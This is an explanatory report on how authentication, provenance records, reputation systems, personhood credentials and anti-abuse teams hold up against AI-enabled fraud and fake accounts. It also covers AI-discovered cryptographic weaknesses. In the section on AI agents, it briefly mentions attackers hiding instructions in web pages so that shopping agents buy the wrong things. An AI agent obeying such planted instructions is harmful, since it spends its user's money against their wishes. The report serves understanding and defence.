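Passkeys have a much better record. When someone sets one up, their device creates a separate pair of keys for that website and gives the site the public key. At each login, the site sends a random number and the device signs it with the private key, usually after a fingerprint or PIN check. The browser uses each key only on the site it belongs to, so it finds no matching key on a fake banking page, however convincing the page looks. The customer also has no code to read out to a fraudulent caller.

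In a comparison of login methods that Google published in 2019, codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attempts and 76% of targeted ones. Security keys, small devices that work on the same principle as passkeys, stopped all of them. In 2022, three employees of the internet company Cloudflare typed their passwords into a fake login page, but the attackers could not get in because the company also required a security key. In *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, Petersson (2026) still ranks the YubiKey, a popular security key, among the best phishing defences people can buy.

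Sites can weaken this protection. *Pass the Passkey* (Olshtein, 2026) found that some sites fail to check whether the device verified its user, which reduces two proofs of identity to one. Sites that keep passwords as a fallback, which is still common, also leave those passwords open to phishing. *Gains in passkey adoption as primary authentication option lag behind availability* (McConvey, 2026) reports that passkey use is rising but that passkeys remain a secondary way to log in. Attackers can also call a help desk, claim to have lost their phone and ask for a reset, and a cloned voice makes the call more persuasive. Account recovery therefore needs checks as strong as those at login.

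### Photographs, videos and cloned voices

C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets a camera or program attach a signed record of how it made a picture or recording, including whether it used AI. Editing software can add later changes to the record. The signature also covers the file's contents, so moving the record to a different file makes the signature invalid.

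In practice these records often disappear, because social media platforms compress uploads and may strip out the attached data. When the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight large platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers it wasn't real, and it did so in the video's description. An invisible watermark in the picture can help software find a lost record, but a platform must still choose to look for the watermark and show the result.

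A device can also sign an image it didn't capture. In 2025 Nikon withdrew the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer used the multiple-exposure feature to make it do this. Users of open-weight image generators can also leave out the C2PA record. C2PA can therefore help a newspaper prove where its own photographs came from, but viewers can't conclude anything from a clip's missing signature while most genuine clips are also unsigned.

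People can still check who is on a live call without any new technology. An employee who gets an urgent call from a director asking for money can hang up and call the director on the number in the company's records. This works because faking the number on an incoming call is far easier than intercepting a call to the real number. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video meeting with deepfakes of senior colleagues. Calling one of those colleagues on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud.

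Families can agree on a code word, as the FBI recommends. This works as long as the word stays secret and a frightened relative remembers to ask for it. A patient criminal might first call another family member to learn the word. Calling the person back on their usual number is harder to defeat, although a thief who has taken over that number will receive the call. The evidence for both methods is mostly anecdotal, but they are free and don't rely on anyone recognising a voice.

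### AI agents and borrowed authority

An AI agent that books flights or buys groceries for someone needs a way to show websites what it is. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, the agent signs each request with a private key, and its operator publishes the public key. A shop can then distinguish a known company's agent from a program using that company's name. A criminal can ignore the standard and have an agent pose as a person with a browser, so signed identities mainly benefit operators who want websites to recognise their agents. Signed identities also don't show that each agent belongs to a different person, since one person can create thousands of keys.

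Verifying an agent's identity does not show what its user has allowed it to do. *Authentication does not equal authorization* (White, 2026) makes a similar point about passkeys, which confirm who logged in but not what they intended. A customer may log in with a genuine passkey and then send money to a scammer. Agents make this problem worse because attackers can hide instructions in web pages that agents read. If an agent follows those instructions and buys the wrong thing, its signature is still valid. An attacker who steals the private key or takes over a session after login also passes the check.

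Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, has customers sign the permission they give an AI agent. A customer might authorise one return flight to Lisbon for no more than £300, and the shop can check the purchase against those terms. A deceived agent could still buy a bad flight, but not £5,000 of gift cards. Narrow permissions also limit the damage from stolen keys, provided people don't approve broad ones to save time.

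### Why standards stall

Suppose senders sign 60% of genuine messages. A recipient who rejects everything unsigned would lose the other 40%, so recipients keep accepting unsigned messages. Senders therefore gain little from signing, and forgers can leave the signature out. Senders and recipients each wait for the other to change, even though both would be better off if all senders signed and all recipients rejected unsigned messages.

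A gatekeeper large enough to refuse unsigned traffic can get senders to sign it, as Google and Yahoo did for bulk email. American card networks used liability instead. From October 2015, a shop or bank that had not adopted chips had to pay for counterfeit fraud that chips would have stopped. According to Visa, counterfeit fraud at shops with chip readers was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015.

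An official deadline without such a penalty may achieve much less. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) gives the example of DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's directory of domain names. The White House told federal agencies to adopt it by December 2009, but almost seventeen years later some federal domains still lack signatures.

Gatekeepers also need a reason to act. Less spam makes Gmail a better product, and banks pay for much of the card fraud they fail to prevent. A social media platform loses little when its users believe a fake video, which helps explain why C2PA records go missing. A California law passed in 2025 is meant to change this by requiring large platforms to show such records from January 2027. Requiring adoption is also risky, because a company that can force everyone to adopt a security standard can also set rules that favor its own products.

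### When AI attacks the mathematics

Better imitation doesn't help anyone forge a cryptographic signature, though AI might make forgery possible by finding mathematical weaknesses in a signature scheme. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described AI-discovered attacks on HAWK, a newly designed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

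Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed more serious discoveries on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld the details and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

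P-256 is the algorithm most suspected of being broken. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the NSA's list of algorithms to look for included P-256 and other curves of the same size, but not RSA or the larger curve P-384. Valsorda concluded that the smaller curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed. Hurst was less sure, because the NSA had already recommended RSA and P-384. Later reports support Valsorda's reading. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, cites a reliable source who said that P-256 was broken. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relays a *New York Times* report of a major vulnerability in elliptic-curve cryptography, which includes P-256.

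Cryptographers call a method broken if an attack takes less work than it should, even if the attack is still impractical. Breaking P-256 was supposed to take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Petersson mentions outside speculation that the new figure is between 2⁶⁴ and 2⁸⁵. At a million billion steps a second, which would require an enormous installation, 2⁶⁴ steps would take about five hours and 2⁸⁵ about 1,200 years. So the public doesn't yet know whether a rich government could carry out the attack or whether nobody could.

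The danger differs between these systems. Caller ID is badly exposed because every call's signature relies on P-256, as do 16 of the 19 root keys behind American carriers' certificates. Anyone who could forge these signatures could make a fake call appear verified. Many passkeys use P-256 too, and Petersson notes that owners can't update an existing YubiKey. But breaking one passkey opens only one account, so if breaking each key takes a lot of computing, an attacker would gain more from a root key. DKIM mostly uses RSA, and chip cards rely on RSA and on secret keys shared with the bank, so the warnings affect them less. C2PA and Web Bot Auth both allow curves of the suspect size.

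So many systems use the same curve that a single flaw in it could make them all fail, and the best protection is the ability to replace it quickly. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, advise states to base digital trust on a set of services that are too expensive to break. Their country, Estonia, has learned that such services also need a way to recover. In 2017, after researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 760,000 Estonian identity cards, the government suspended the cards' certificates, and many holders replaced their certificates online.

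Replacing a signature method takes longer than adding a new one. Valsorda points out that a system is safe only once it no longer trusts any vulnerable key, because an attacker can forge signatures for any such key it still accepts. Thiers (2026) writes in *Passkeys in the post-quantum era* that passkeys need more than new algorithms, because the small chips in security keys have limited capacity and the certificates that authenticate the devices must also change.

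Schneier was surprised by the advice to hurry, because cryptographers have studied the post-quantum methods for less time and AI might find flaws in them too. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. Anthropic published four papers on these methods on 30 November. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that three of them supported the methods' security, and that the attack in the fourth would need a quantum computer and more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

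Keeping the P-256 attack secret gives defenders some time. OpenAI has decided to steer its researchers away from cryptography, which Schneier expects to help for only a few months, until open-weight models catch up. Catching up could take longer, because the companies made their discoveries with models more capable than any they had released.

The web should be able to move within that time. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) says Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. About a quarter of the web's certificates depend on such keys, but Hurst cites a figure from Google's announcement that more than 99% of those certificates expire before the deadline. Most sites will receive a replacement automatically, and every browser already accepts the alternatives. With caller ID, by contrast, carriers can't switch to a different signature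 until all the others can check it. The P-256 root keys for caller ID remain valid until at least 2035, and in early December nobody had set a date for replacing them.

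## Can reputation systems and blocklists withstand unlimited fake accounts?

Once authentication shows that several messages came from the same sender, people can judge that sender by past behaviour. Gmail does this with email domains, and eBay shoppers do it with sellers. But a cheat can start again under a new name, or create hundreds of accounts that praise one another. In a Sybil attack, someone creates many false identities to gain influence in a system. AI makes these attacks much easier, because one person can run thousands of accounts that each write like someone different. Reputation still works where every account requires something AI can't produce, such as money, a scarce internet address or a living person who may have only one account. Many sites ask for a phone number instead, but in many countries criminals can get one verified for a few cents.

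### What a good record is worth

A reputation discourages cheating if it takes time to build, brings in money and disappears when its owner cheats. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured how much money a reputation brings in. An established dealer with excellent ratings sold matched pairs of vintage postcard lots, one under the dealer's usual name and the other under a new name. The established name raised what buyers would pay by 8.1% of the selling price.

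A premium of that size is worth about $4,000 a year to a dealer with annual sales of $50,000, who would be foolish to risk it by cheating on a $30 order. But the premium would do little to stop a dealer who is about to retire from taking $20,000 of orders, sending nothing and disappearing.

The experiment involved one dealer and one kind of collectible, and it did not test whether ratings reduce cheating. A 2003 draft by Resnick and colleagues also describes a second experiment, in which one or two negative ratings did not lower the prices new sellers received. Buyers may already have been so wary of newcomers that they learned little from a bad rating.

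### Why newcomers have to earn trust

That wariness is reasonable if new names are free. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied a game in which strangers meet at random, see each other's records and decide whether to cooperate or cheat. Players can drop a bad record at any time by taking a new name.

If everyone treats newcomers well, a player can cheat, change names and be trusted again at once. "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" shows that a community can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means treating them poorly until they have built a good record. If a player can gain $5 by cheating, a newcomer must lose at least $5 through this poor treatment. Honest newcomers bear the same loss, which is the social cost in the title.

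Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium of the game sustains significantly more cooperation than this one. The proof assumes many players who eventually leave the game, can change identities, and sometimes cheat by mistake. Mistakes matter because, without them, a community could deter all cheating by threatening to end all cooperation after the first offence. If players do make mistakes, one of them would soon trigger the threat and cooperation would collapse.

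They also considered two ways to spare newcomers from distrust. An entry fee lets people trust newcomers immediately, but it keeps out those who cannot afford it. The other way is to give each person one free pseudonym that they can't replace. Ford and Strauss (2008) similarly argue that people behave badly online because they can discard their identities, not because they are anonymous.

Entry requirements protect a community only if a cheat has to spend time, effort or money to meet them. A forum might require new members to post fifty helpful comments before they can vote. That would take a person several hours, but a language model could write the comments in minutes.

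### Douceur's result

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proves that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks, in which one attacker uses many fake identities, are always possible except under extreme assumptions. The model favors defenders in other ways, since every message arrives and everyone can use cryptography. But participants know one another only through messages, so they can't meet in person to count how many of them there are.

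One way to check newcomers is to give each of them a task that takes up most of a computer's capacity, such as a hard puzzle. Another is to accept anyone for whom a certain number of accepted identities, *q*, will vouch. Douceur proved four limits on these methods:

- An attacker with ρ (rho) times the resources of the weakest participant can present ρ identities. If the weakest participant has an old phone and the attacker's server is 1,000 times as powerful, the attacker can pass as 1,000 people.
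- If the puzzles don't all run at the same time, an attacker can create any number of identities, because one computer can solve them in turn.
- A group of attackers can create any number of identities through vouching if it has at least *q* members, or if its resources match those of *q* plus the group's size in minimal participants.
- If honest participants check newcomers at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can present as many identities as the number of honest participants divided by *q*. With 1,000 honest participants and ten vouchers required, that is 100.

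Participants could prevent Sybil attacks without an authority only if they all had nearly identical resources and checked every identity simultaneously. If they relied on vouching, each identity would also need vouches from more participants than there are dishonest or faulty ones in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network.

AI does not change this proof, which does not depend on human labour. But many websites managed without strict identity checks because running fake accounts was tedious. AI makes it easier, so those websites are now more exposed to the problem Douceur described.

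### Blocklists and scarce addresses

A blocklist is a shared record of bad reputations. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam, publishes lists of internet addresses and domains that it has linked to spam, malicious software or hijacked computers. When a computer tries to deliver an email, the recipient's mail server can check whether the sending computer's address is listed. If it is, the server can refuse the email without reading it, so using AI to write more convincing emails doesn't help a spammer whose address is on the list.

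A blocked spammer needs a new IP address, and these are scarce under the older addressing system, IPv4, which has only about 4.3 billion. Companies trade them for tens of dollars each. Douceur pointed out that a system that identifies computers by address relies, perhaps without its designers realising it, on the central body that hands out addresses. He warned that the newer system, IPv6, could undermine this protection. A single home connection on IPv6 commonly gets 2⁶⁴ addresses, more than four billion times as many as in all of IPv4. Blocklists can adapt by listing the whole block of addresses that a customer receives.

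Domains are less scarce, since many cost about $10 a year. Spamhaus keeps a separate list of domains that first appeared within the past day, so that mail servers can filter them more strictly. AI can't shorten the time a new domain spends on that list, but spammers can buy domains in advance and let them age.

Criminals can also use an address with a good reputation, for example by hijacking someone's home computer. Companies that sell fake accounts send their traffic through mobile phone networks, where many customers may share an address, so blocking it would shut out innocent people. If AI makes it easier to hijack computers, it will weaken blocklists, even though it can't create new IPv4 addresses.

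### Using friendships to find fakes

Networks might be able to use real friendships, instead of a central authority, to limit fake accounts. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) assumes that fake accounts can befriend one another freely but have trouble winning the trust of real people. Even a huge cluster of fakes would then be connected to honest users by only a few friendships.

SybilGuard finds this bottleneck by tracing routes from friend to friend. Each user always forwards routes from a given friend to the same other friend, so routes that cross a friendship in the same direction merge and stay together. A user accepts a newcomer only if their routes meet and the newcomer has registered at the meeting point. Honest users' routes are long enough that they nearly always meet. Routes from the fakes can reach honest users only through the few friendships between the two groups,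 where the routes merge and leave few places to register. The length of a route therefore limits how many fakes can get in through each of these friendships, however many the attacker creates.

An improved version replaced each long route with many short ones. In a simulated network of a million honest users, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues (2008), in *SybilLimit*, compared the two:

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
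|---|---|---|
| Fakes accepted per friendship with an honest user | About 2,000 | About 10 |
| How this grows with the number of honest users, *n* | √*n* × log *n* | log *n* |
| Friendships needed for fakes to outnumber honest users | About 500 | About 100,000 |
| Friendships beyond which there is no limit on fakes | About 15,000 | About 100,000 |

The guarantees cover nearly all honest users. They require the honest part of the network to be well connected, so that a short random walk through it could end almost anywhere. Yu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 steps were enough in three real networks, including the blogging site LiveJournal. A small community with few outside ties could look like a cluster of fakes, and its members might be rejected.

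AI threatens SybilLimit's assumption that attackers can't easily befriend real users. Suppose befriending a stranger online takes $5 of human effort. The 100,000 friendships needed to overwhelm SybilLimit would then cost $500,000. If a chatbot could make each one for five cents, the total would fall to $5,000. SybilLimit would still admit only about ten fakes per friendship, but an attacker could afford many more friendships. Yu and colleagues specified that friendships should reflect real-world trust, so the method suits a network of coworkers who have met better than a site where people accept requests from strangers.

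### When AI does the work

The same arithmetic applies to any fake account:

profit = earnings before the ban − cost of labour − other costs

Suppose an account earns $30 from scams before the site bans it, and building it up takes $40 of human labour. The attacker loses $10 on each account and has no reason to continue. If AI cuts the labour to $1, each account earns a $29 profit, and 10,000 accounts earn $290,000. The attack stays profitable until the site adds about $29 in other costs per account. If the site also catches accounts sooner, so that each brings in only $10, adding $9 is enough.

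Phone verification adds far less than that. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards will receive a site's text message and pass on the code. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index of their prices. Over the year to July 2025, the average price of one verification was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID. It was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, which spreads its cost.

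Some of these purchases fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American accounts on Facebook, one large seller's phone numbers worked only 21% of the time, while another's worked more than 90%. At 26 cents a try, a 21% success rate raises the price of a working account to about $1.24, still far below $29.

These prices are for new accounts with no record, and accounts with some standing cost more. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a shop that charges from £5 to €300 for Google advertising accounts, which it says Google trusts more than ordinary ones. If a seller can transfer a good record to a stranger, the record no longer shows how the account's current user has behaved.

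Fake accounts are already affecting sites that depend on votes and comments. The news-sharing site Digg relaunched and then closed again in March 2026. According to Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026), its chief executive said that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and that "None of it was enough." A struggling company has reason to blame outsiders, but larger sites have the problem too. Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026). Neither figure shows how many of the accounts used AI. The University of Cambridge mentions one network that did, in which 1,140 accounts on X held automated conversations. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026) that such groups could make a fringe opinion look like a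 consensus.

Fake reviews can directly distort a reputation system. If a product has 50 honest reviews that average three stars, adding 100 fake five-star reviews raises the average to 4.3. The phone verifications for 100 Amazon accounts would cost about $12 at the Cambridge index's average price. A shop can raise that cost by accepting reviews only from buyers, though a dishonest seller can secretly refund the fake reviewers.

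### What else a site can make scarce

| Remedy | What it makes scarce | How attackers get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Money | Earn more than the deposit before a ban |
| Phone number | SIM cards | Rent numbers from a SIM farm |
| Government document | Official records | Forge an image, or buy a verified account |
| Biometric check | Human bodies | Fake a selfie, or pay people to be scanned |
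| Vouching | Trust between people | Befriend real users, or pay them |
| Personhood credential | One credential per person from each issuer | Rent or steal credentials |

A refundable deposit fits the example best. If an attacker loses $29 each time the site bans a fake account, the attack is no longer profitable. An honest user gets the deposit back and, at 5% interest, loses only $1.45 for each year the site holds it. But some people can't spare $29, and honest users who are wrongly banned lose their deposits.

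Raising the price of phone numbers has a wider effect, because so many sites use them to verify accounts. In April 2025, Britain became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. But a law in one country does little to stop fake accounts on Facebook, because an account registered in Russia can post about American politics without most readers noticing. It should help more on WhatsApp and Telegram, where users' numbers are visible, so attackers need local ones. In the month before national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, probably because more people were buying verifications for political campaigns.

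Documents and faces are weaker evidence when a site sees them only through a camera, because AI can generate images of both. A passport's chip is harder to fake, since the issuing government has digitally signed its contents. Reddit has chosen a lighter check, requiring suspicious accounts to use a passkey or Face ID (Engadget, *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*). This makes automation more awkward, but *How to save the internet* (Birchall, 2026) points out that a passkey shows only that someone controls a device. The same person could control thousands of accounts.

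### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is meant to limit how many accounts each person can have without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) requires that each issuer give an eligible person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to connect that person's activity on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer work together.

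First, a government or other issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials. Part of the check must depend on something physical, such as an office visit or a passport. The applicant then stores the credential on a phone. When they join a forum, the phone proves that they have a valid credential that nobody has yet used there. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. The forum receives a pseudonym that works only there. If it bans the user, it can refuse any further account based on the same credential.

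Adler and colleagues want several organisations to issue credentials, so that no single one decides who counts as a person. With five issuers, someone could have up to five accounts on a forum that accepts credentials from all of them, which is still too few for a large Sybil attack. The credential limits how many accounts someone can misuse but does not show who is typing, so the holder could also let an AI system run an account.

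The scheme relies on AI being unable to appear in person or forge cryptographic proofs. AI has already helped researchers find weaknesses in widely used cryptography, so issuers would be wise to choose methods they can replace quickly.

Ford and Strauss proposed issuing pseudonyms at "pseudonym parties", which people attend in person. If the parties all happen at the same time, nobody can attend two. This nearly satisfies Douceur's conditions, because each person has only one body and the organisers check everyone at once. The drawback is that everyone has to turn up.

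The largest system in use is World ID, from a company that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. Adler and Hitzig worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, though it says it does not endorse World ID. About 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), roughly three times as many as in July 2024. That is only about 0.2% of the world's population, so a large site that required World ID would lose almost all its users.

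World ID offers three levels of proof: a selfie, a government document, or an iris scan by a device called the Orb. Each company using World ID chooses which level to require. World's app is now available in more than 150 countries, but its "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). In October 2026, the video-call service Zoom and several financial firms said they were adopting the technology (Nusca, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, 2026).

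There is little evidence that verifying that users are real people works. The musician Anderson .Paak used World's system to reserve 1,000 concert tickets for verified people, and it reportedly blocked more than 100,000 attempts by bots. That figure comes from a company event and doesn't show how many tickets ended up with resellers. Ticket sales are still a promising use, because a limit per person directly prevents bulk buying.

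### Privacy, exclusion and rented identities

Several European countries temporarily restricted World's technology over privacy concerns. People can't change their irises the way they can change a stolen password. World replies that the Orb deletes its photographs after turning them into an encrypted code, that the company can't read the code, and that much of its software is open to inspection. This is a better design than a database of faces, but any issuer that limits each person to one credential must keep something it can compare with new applicants. Most users also can't check that an Orb runs the published software, and Adler and colleagues list this kind of verification as an unsolved problem.

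How much privacy personhood credentials sacrifice or protect also depends on what sites would otherwise require. If fake accounts become unbearable, sites may demand a passport from everyone, which would reveal far more. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* quotes Reddit's promise that no system it uses will reveal users' real identities to Reddit or their usernames to anyone else.

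It is harder to keep credentials from excluding people. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and a hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents. Adler and colleagues suggest using several kinds of issuer and making credentials optional for basic services. They add that people without documents already suffer when sites distrust strangers, and might benefit from a credential that is easier to get. But they recognise that readers may dismiss what unverified users write, which could make an optional credential necessary in practice.

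An issuer could also abuse its position by creating credentials for people who do not exist. A government that runs propaganda accounts would have an obvious motive. Audits would help, and so would letting each site decide which issuers to trust.

The most serious practical objection is that people will rent out their credentials. DomainTools has already found a shop selling TikTok accounts advertised as having passed China's real-name check. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and hand them over to bots, if sites let each credential verify unlimited accounts. They propose that each site strictly limit the number of accounts per credential. An attacker who wants 10,000 accounts would then have to find about 10,000 willing people, and replace them after every ban.

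That makes large attacks slower and easier to notice, but the price of a credential still matters. In the earlier example, an attacker could pay up to $29 to rent one and still break even. Many people would accept less, especially if they never planned to use the site and so wouldn't mind being banned. Requiring a new face scan at each login would raise the rent, since the owner would have to keep cooperating, but it would also annoy honest users. A site can instead limit what a new account can earn, for example by holding a new seller's payments until buyers confirm delivery. If that cuts the earnings from a fake account to $5, an attacker who rents a credential for $10 would lose money.

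## Can professional anti-abuse teams keep up with automated abuse?

Large companies employ anti-abuse teams to detect, investigate and stop misuse of their services, such as fake accounts and dishonest sellers. These teams have kept up best where they can see the abuse, their employer loses money when they miss it, and they soon find out about their mistakes. Banks meet all these conditions when fighting card fraud, but few of them when looking for money laundering, where they have achieved little despite enormous spending. AI companies now employ similar teams, but no team can see what people do with a downloaded model.

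### From alert to appeal

Suppose a thief uses stolen card details to order a £900 phone. The bank's software compares the order with the customer's usual purchases and gives it a risk score. It approves orders with low scores, blocks those with very high scores and raises an alert for some of those in between.

Staff can't look at every alert at once, so the bank ranks them, a step called triage. It can sensibly rank them by multiplying the chance of fraud by the amount at stake. A 2% chance of losing £50,000 is an expected loss of £1,000, so it comes before a 90% chance of losing £100, which is an expected loss of £90. An investigator then looks for connections, such as a delivery address that appears on other disputed orders, and may call the customer. The bank can refuse the payment, replace the card and warn other banks. It also needs a way for customers to appeal when it blocks them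 by mistake.

Email providers leave almost all spam filtering to software, and their investigators study whole campaigns rather than single messages. Recipients help by marking messages as spam or moving legitimate ones out of the spam folder. Social media platforms need more human judgement, because the same words may be a threat in one post and a joke in another.

Staff who meet customers in person can notice things that software can't. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and came back to their branch because the roofers wanted £15,000 more. A member of staff called the police, who arrested two people waiting outside in a van. British branches made 12,034 such calls in 2025 and prevented an estimated £58.8 million of losses, or about £4,900 per call. But this safeguard doesn't protect a customer who pays a scammer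 through a phone app.

### What the teams catch and miss

In 2025, British banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment, and failed to stop £703 million. They stopped about 70% of what criminals tried to steal. Criminals tried to steal about 6% more than in 2024, but losses fell by 5%. Card fraud cost 5.7p per £100 spent, down from 8.4p in 2016.

Criminals now commit more thefts of smaller amounts. The average loss from a fraudulent remote purchase fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while card fraud cases of all kinds reached a record 3.8 million. A bank still has to cancel the card and deal with the customer in each case, so its workload can grow even when thieves steal no more money overall.

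Banks are doing worse against authorised fraud, in which a criminal tricks customers into making the payment themselves. Losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576 million. Banks have made progress against scams that divert money meant for someone else, partly by checking that the payee's name matches the account. But losses from scams in which the victim means to pay the criminal, such as fake investments, rose by 35% to £437 million. Some of these scams began years earlier, and the total includes payments outside Britain's reimbursement rule, which helps explain why it rose while scams covered by the rule fell.

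Payment fraud of all kinds across Europe came to €4.2 billion in 2024, about 0.002% of the value of all payments, according to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025). This rate is far below the British card figure, largely because the payments include very large transfers between businesses.

Email providers publish less about their teams' size and cost. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day. If both figures are right, up to 15 million unwanted messages get through each day.

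Among the platforms, Meta has said that about 40,000 people work on safety and security, of whom about 15,000 review content. Others have cut staff. According to Australia's online safety regulator, Twitter, now X, cut its trust and safety staff by 30%, and the engineers among them by 80%, in the months after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Its responses to reports of hateful tweets became 20% slower.

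Platforms increasingly rely on automation instead. When TikTok planned to cut hundreds of British moderation jobs in 2025, it said that software already made more than 85% of its removals. That figure doesn't show how much harmful material the software missed or how many of its removals were mistakes. Meta estimated in January 2025 that one or two of every ten removals it made may have been mistakes.

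### Where criminals depend on a few banks

When a criminal can easily send more messages, a team can do more damage by taking away something that is hard to replace than by blocking messages one by one. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for such a weak point in the spam trade. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, visited the sites, and ordered medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software.

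Each sale needed a domain name, a web server, a bank to take the payment and a supplier to ship the goods. Spammers could switch servers almost immediately and buy a new domain for under a dollar, so domains weren't a weak point, even though one Russian company had registered almost 40% of them. Banks were much harder to replace. Just three handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods, few others would knowingly accept such customers, and opening a new account took days or weeks.

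This suggested that cutting off payments would hurt spammers, but few people had tried it. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied what happened when the owners of drug and software brands began trying it. An investigator bought something from a seller to identify the seller's bank. The brand owner then complained to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank. The seller usually stopped using the account within 30 days.

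McCoy and colleagues kept placing orders with the sellers. When an account went out of use, they recorded what happened to their next purchase:

| Next purchase from the same seller | Accounts with no complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

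Complaints rarely put a seller out of business immediately, since the share with no further sales was almost the same in both groups. They mainly made sellers change banks. That was expensive because banks typically held back part of a seller's revenue as security, and a seller that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million.

Complaints did more damage to sellers of pirated software. One software maker had pursued every seller and then each new account the seller opened. No further purchase succeeded in 6 of the 16 software cases with a complaint, compared with 8 of the 44 without one. These numbers are small, and brand owners did not choose their targets at random. But during the campaign, one seller told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on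 the OEM era", meaning the trade in pirated software.

Sellers found ways to resist. Two software sellers stopped selling the complaining company's products, because only a brand's owner could file a complaint about them. Drug sellers disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. Some demanded identity documents from new buyers to keep investigators out, which also put off customers. One person who advertised for such a seller reported that only about 10% of orders now went through.

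*Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that payment pressure could also limit services that knock websites offline for a fee. Google (2015) reported that it raised the black-market price of Google accounts by 30% to 40%, partly by studying what sellers of fake accounts depended on. But pressure has to continue. When Twitter suspended millions of fake accounts in an operation with outside researchers, 90% of newly bought accounts no longer worked on arrival, but two weeks later that share had fallen to 50%.

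AI can write a spammer's adverts and build the shop, but it can't supply a bank willing to take the payments. Cryptocurrency threatens this approach more than AI does. Software sellers who tried Bitcoin around 2012 had little success, but ransomware gangs and investment scammers now often take cryptocurrency. Many victims still buy it with money from a bank account, so their bank has one chance to stop the payment.

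### The poor record of money-laundering checks

Banks must also look for money laundering, which means disguising criminal profits as legitimate income. Their software flags unusual transactions, and staff report the suspicious ones to the authorities. In the early 2020s, Dutch banks alone had about 13,000 people doing this work and spent about €1.4 billion a year on it.

*Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) estimates that worldwide efforts to stop money laundering affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost more than 100 times what they recover. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind this estimate. Authorities intercept about $3 billion a year of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

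Pol concedes that the data are too poor for a definitive finding. Recovered money is also a narrow measure of success, since it doesn't count crimes the checks prevented. But if the checks deterred criminals, laundering should have become rarer or more expensive, and Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, found no evidence that it had. Poor data could hide a modest effect, but probably not one large enough to justify the cost.

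The better defence of the system is that it helps the police. Nazzari and Reuter found evidence that it does, and Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) explains that banks' reports often corroborate evidence against drug traffickers and people smugglers or add details about them. Judge and Kashyap's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) also describes the system as expensive and apparently far from effective, but proposes ways to improve it.

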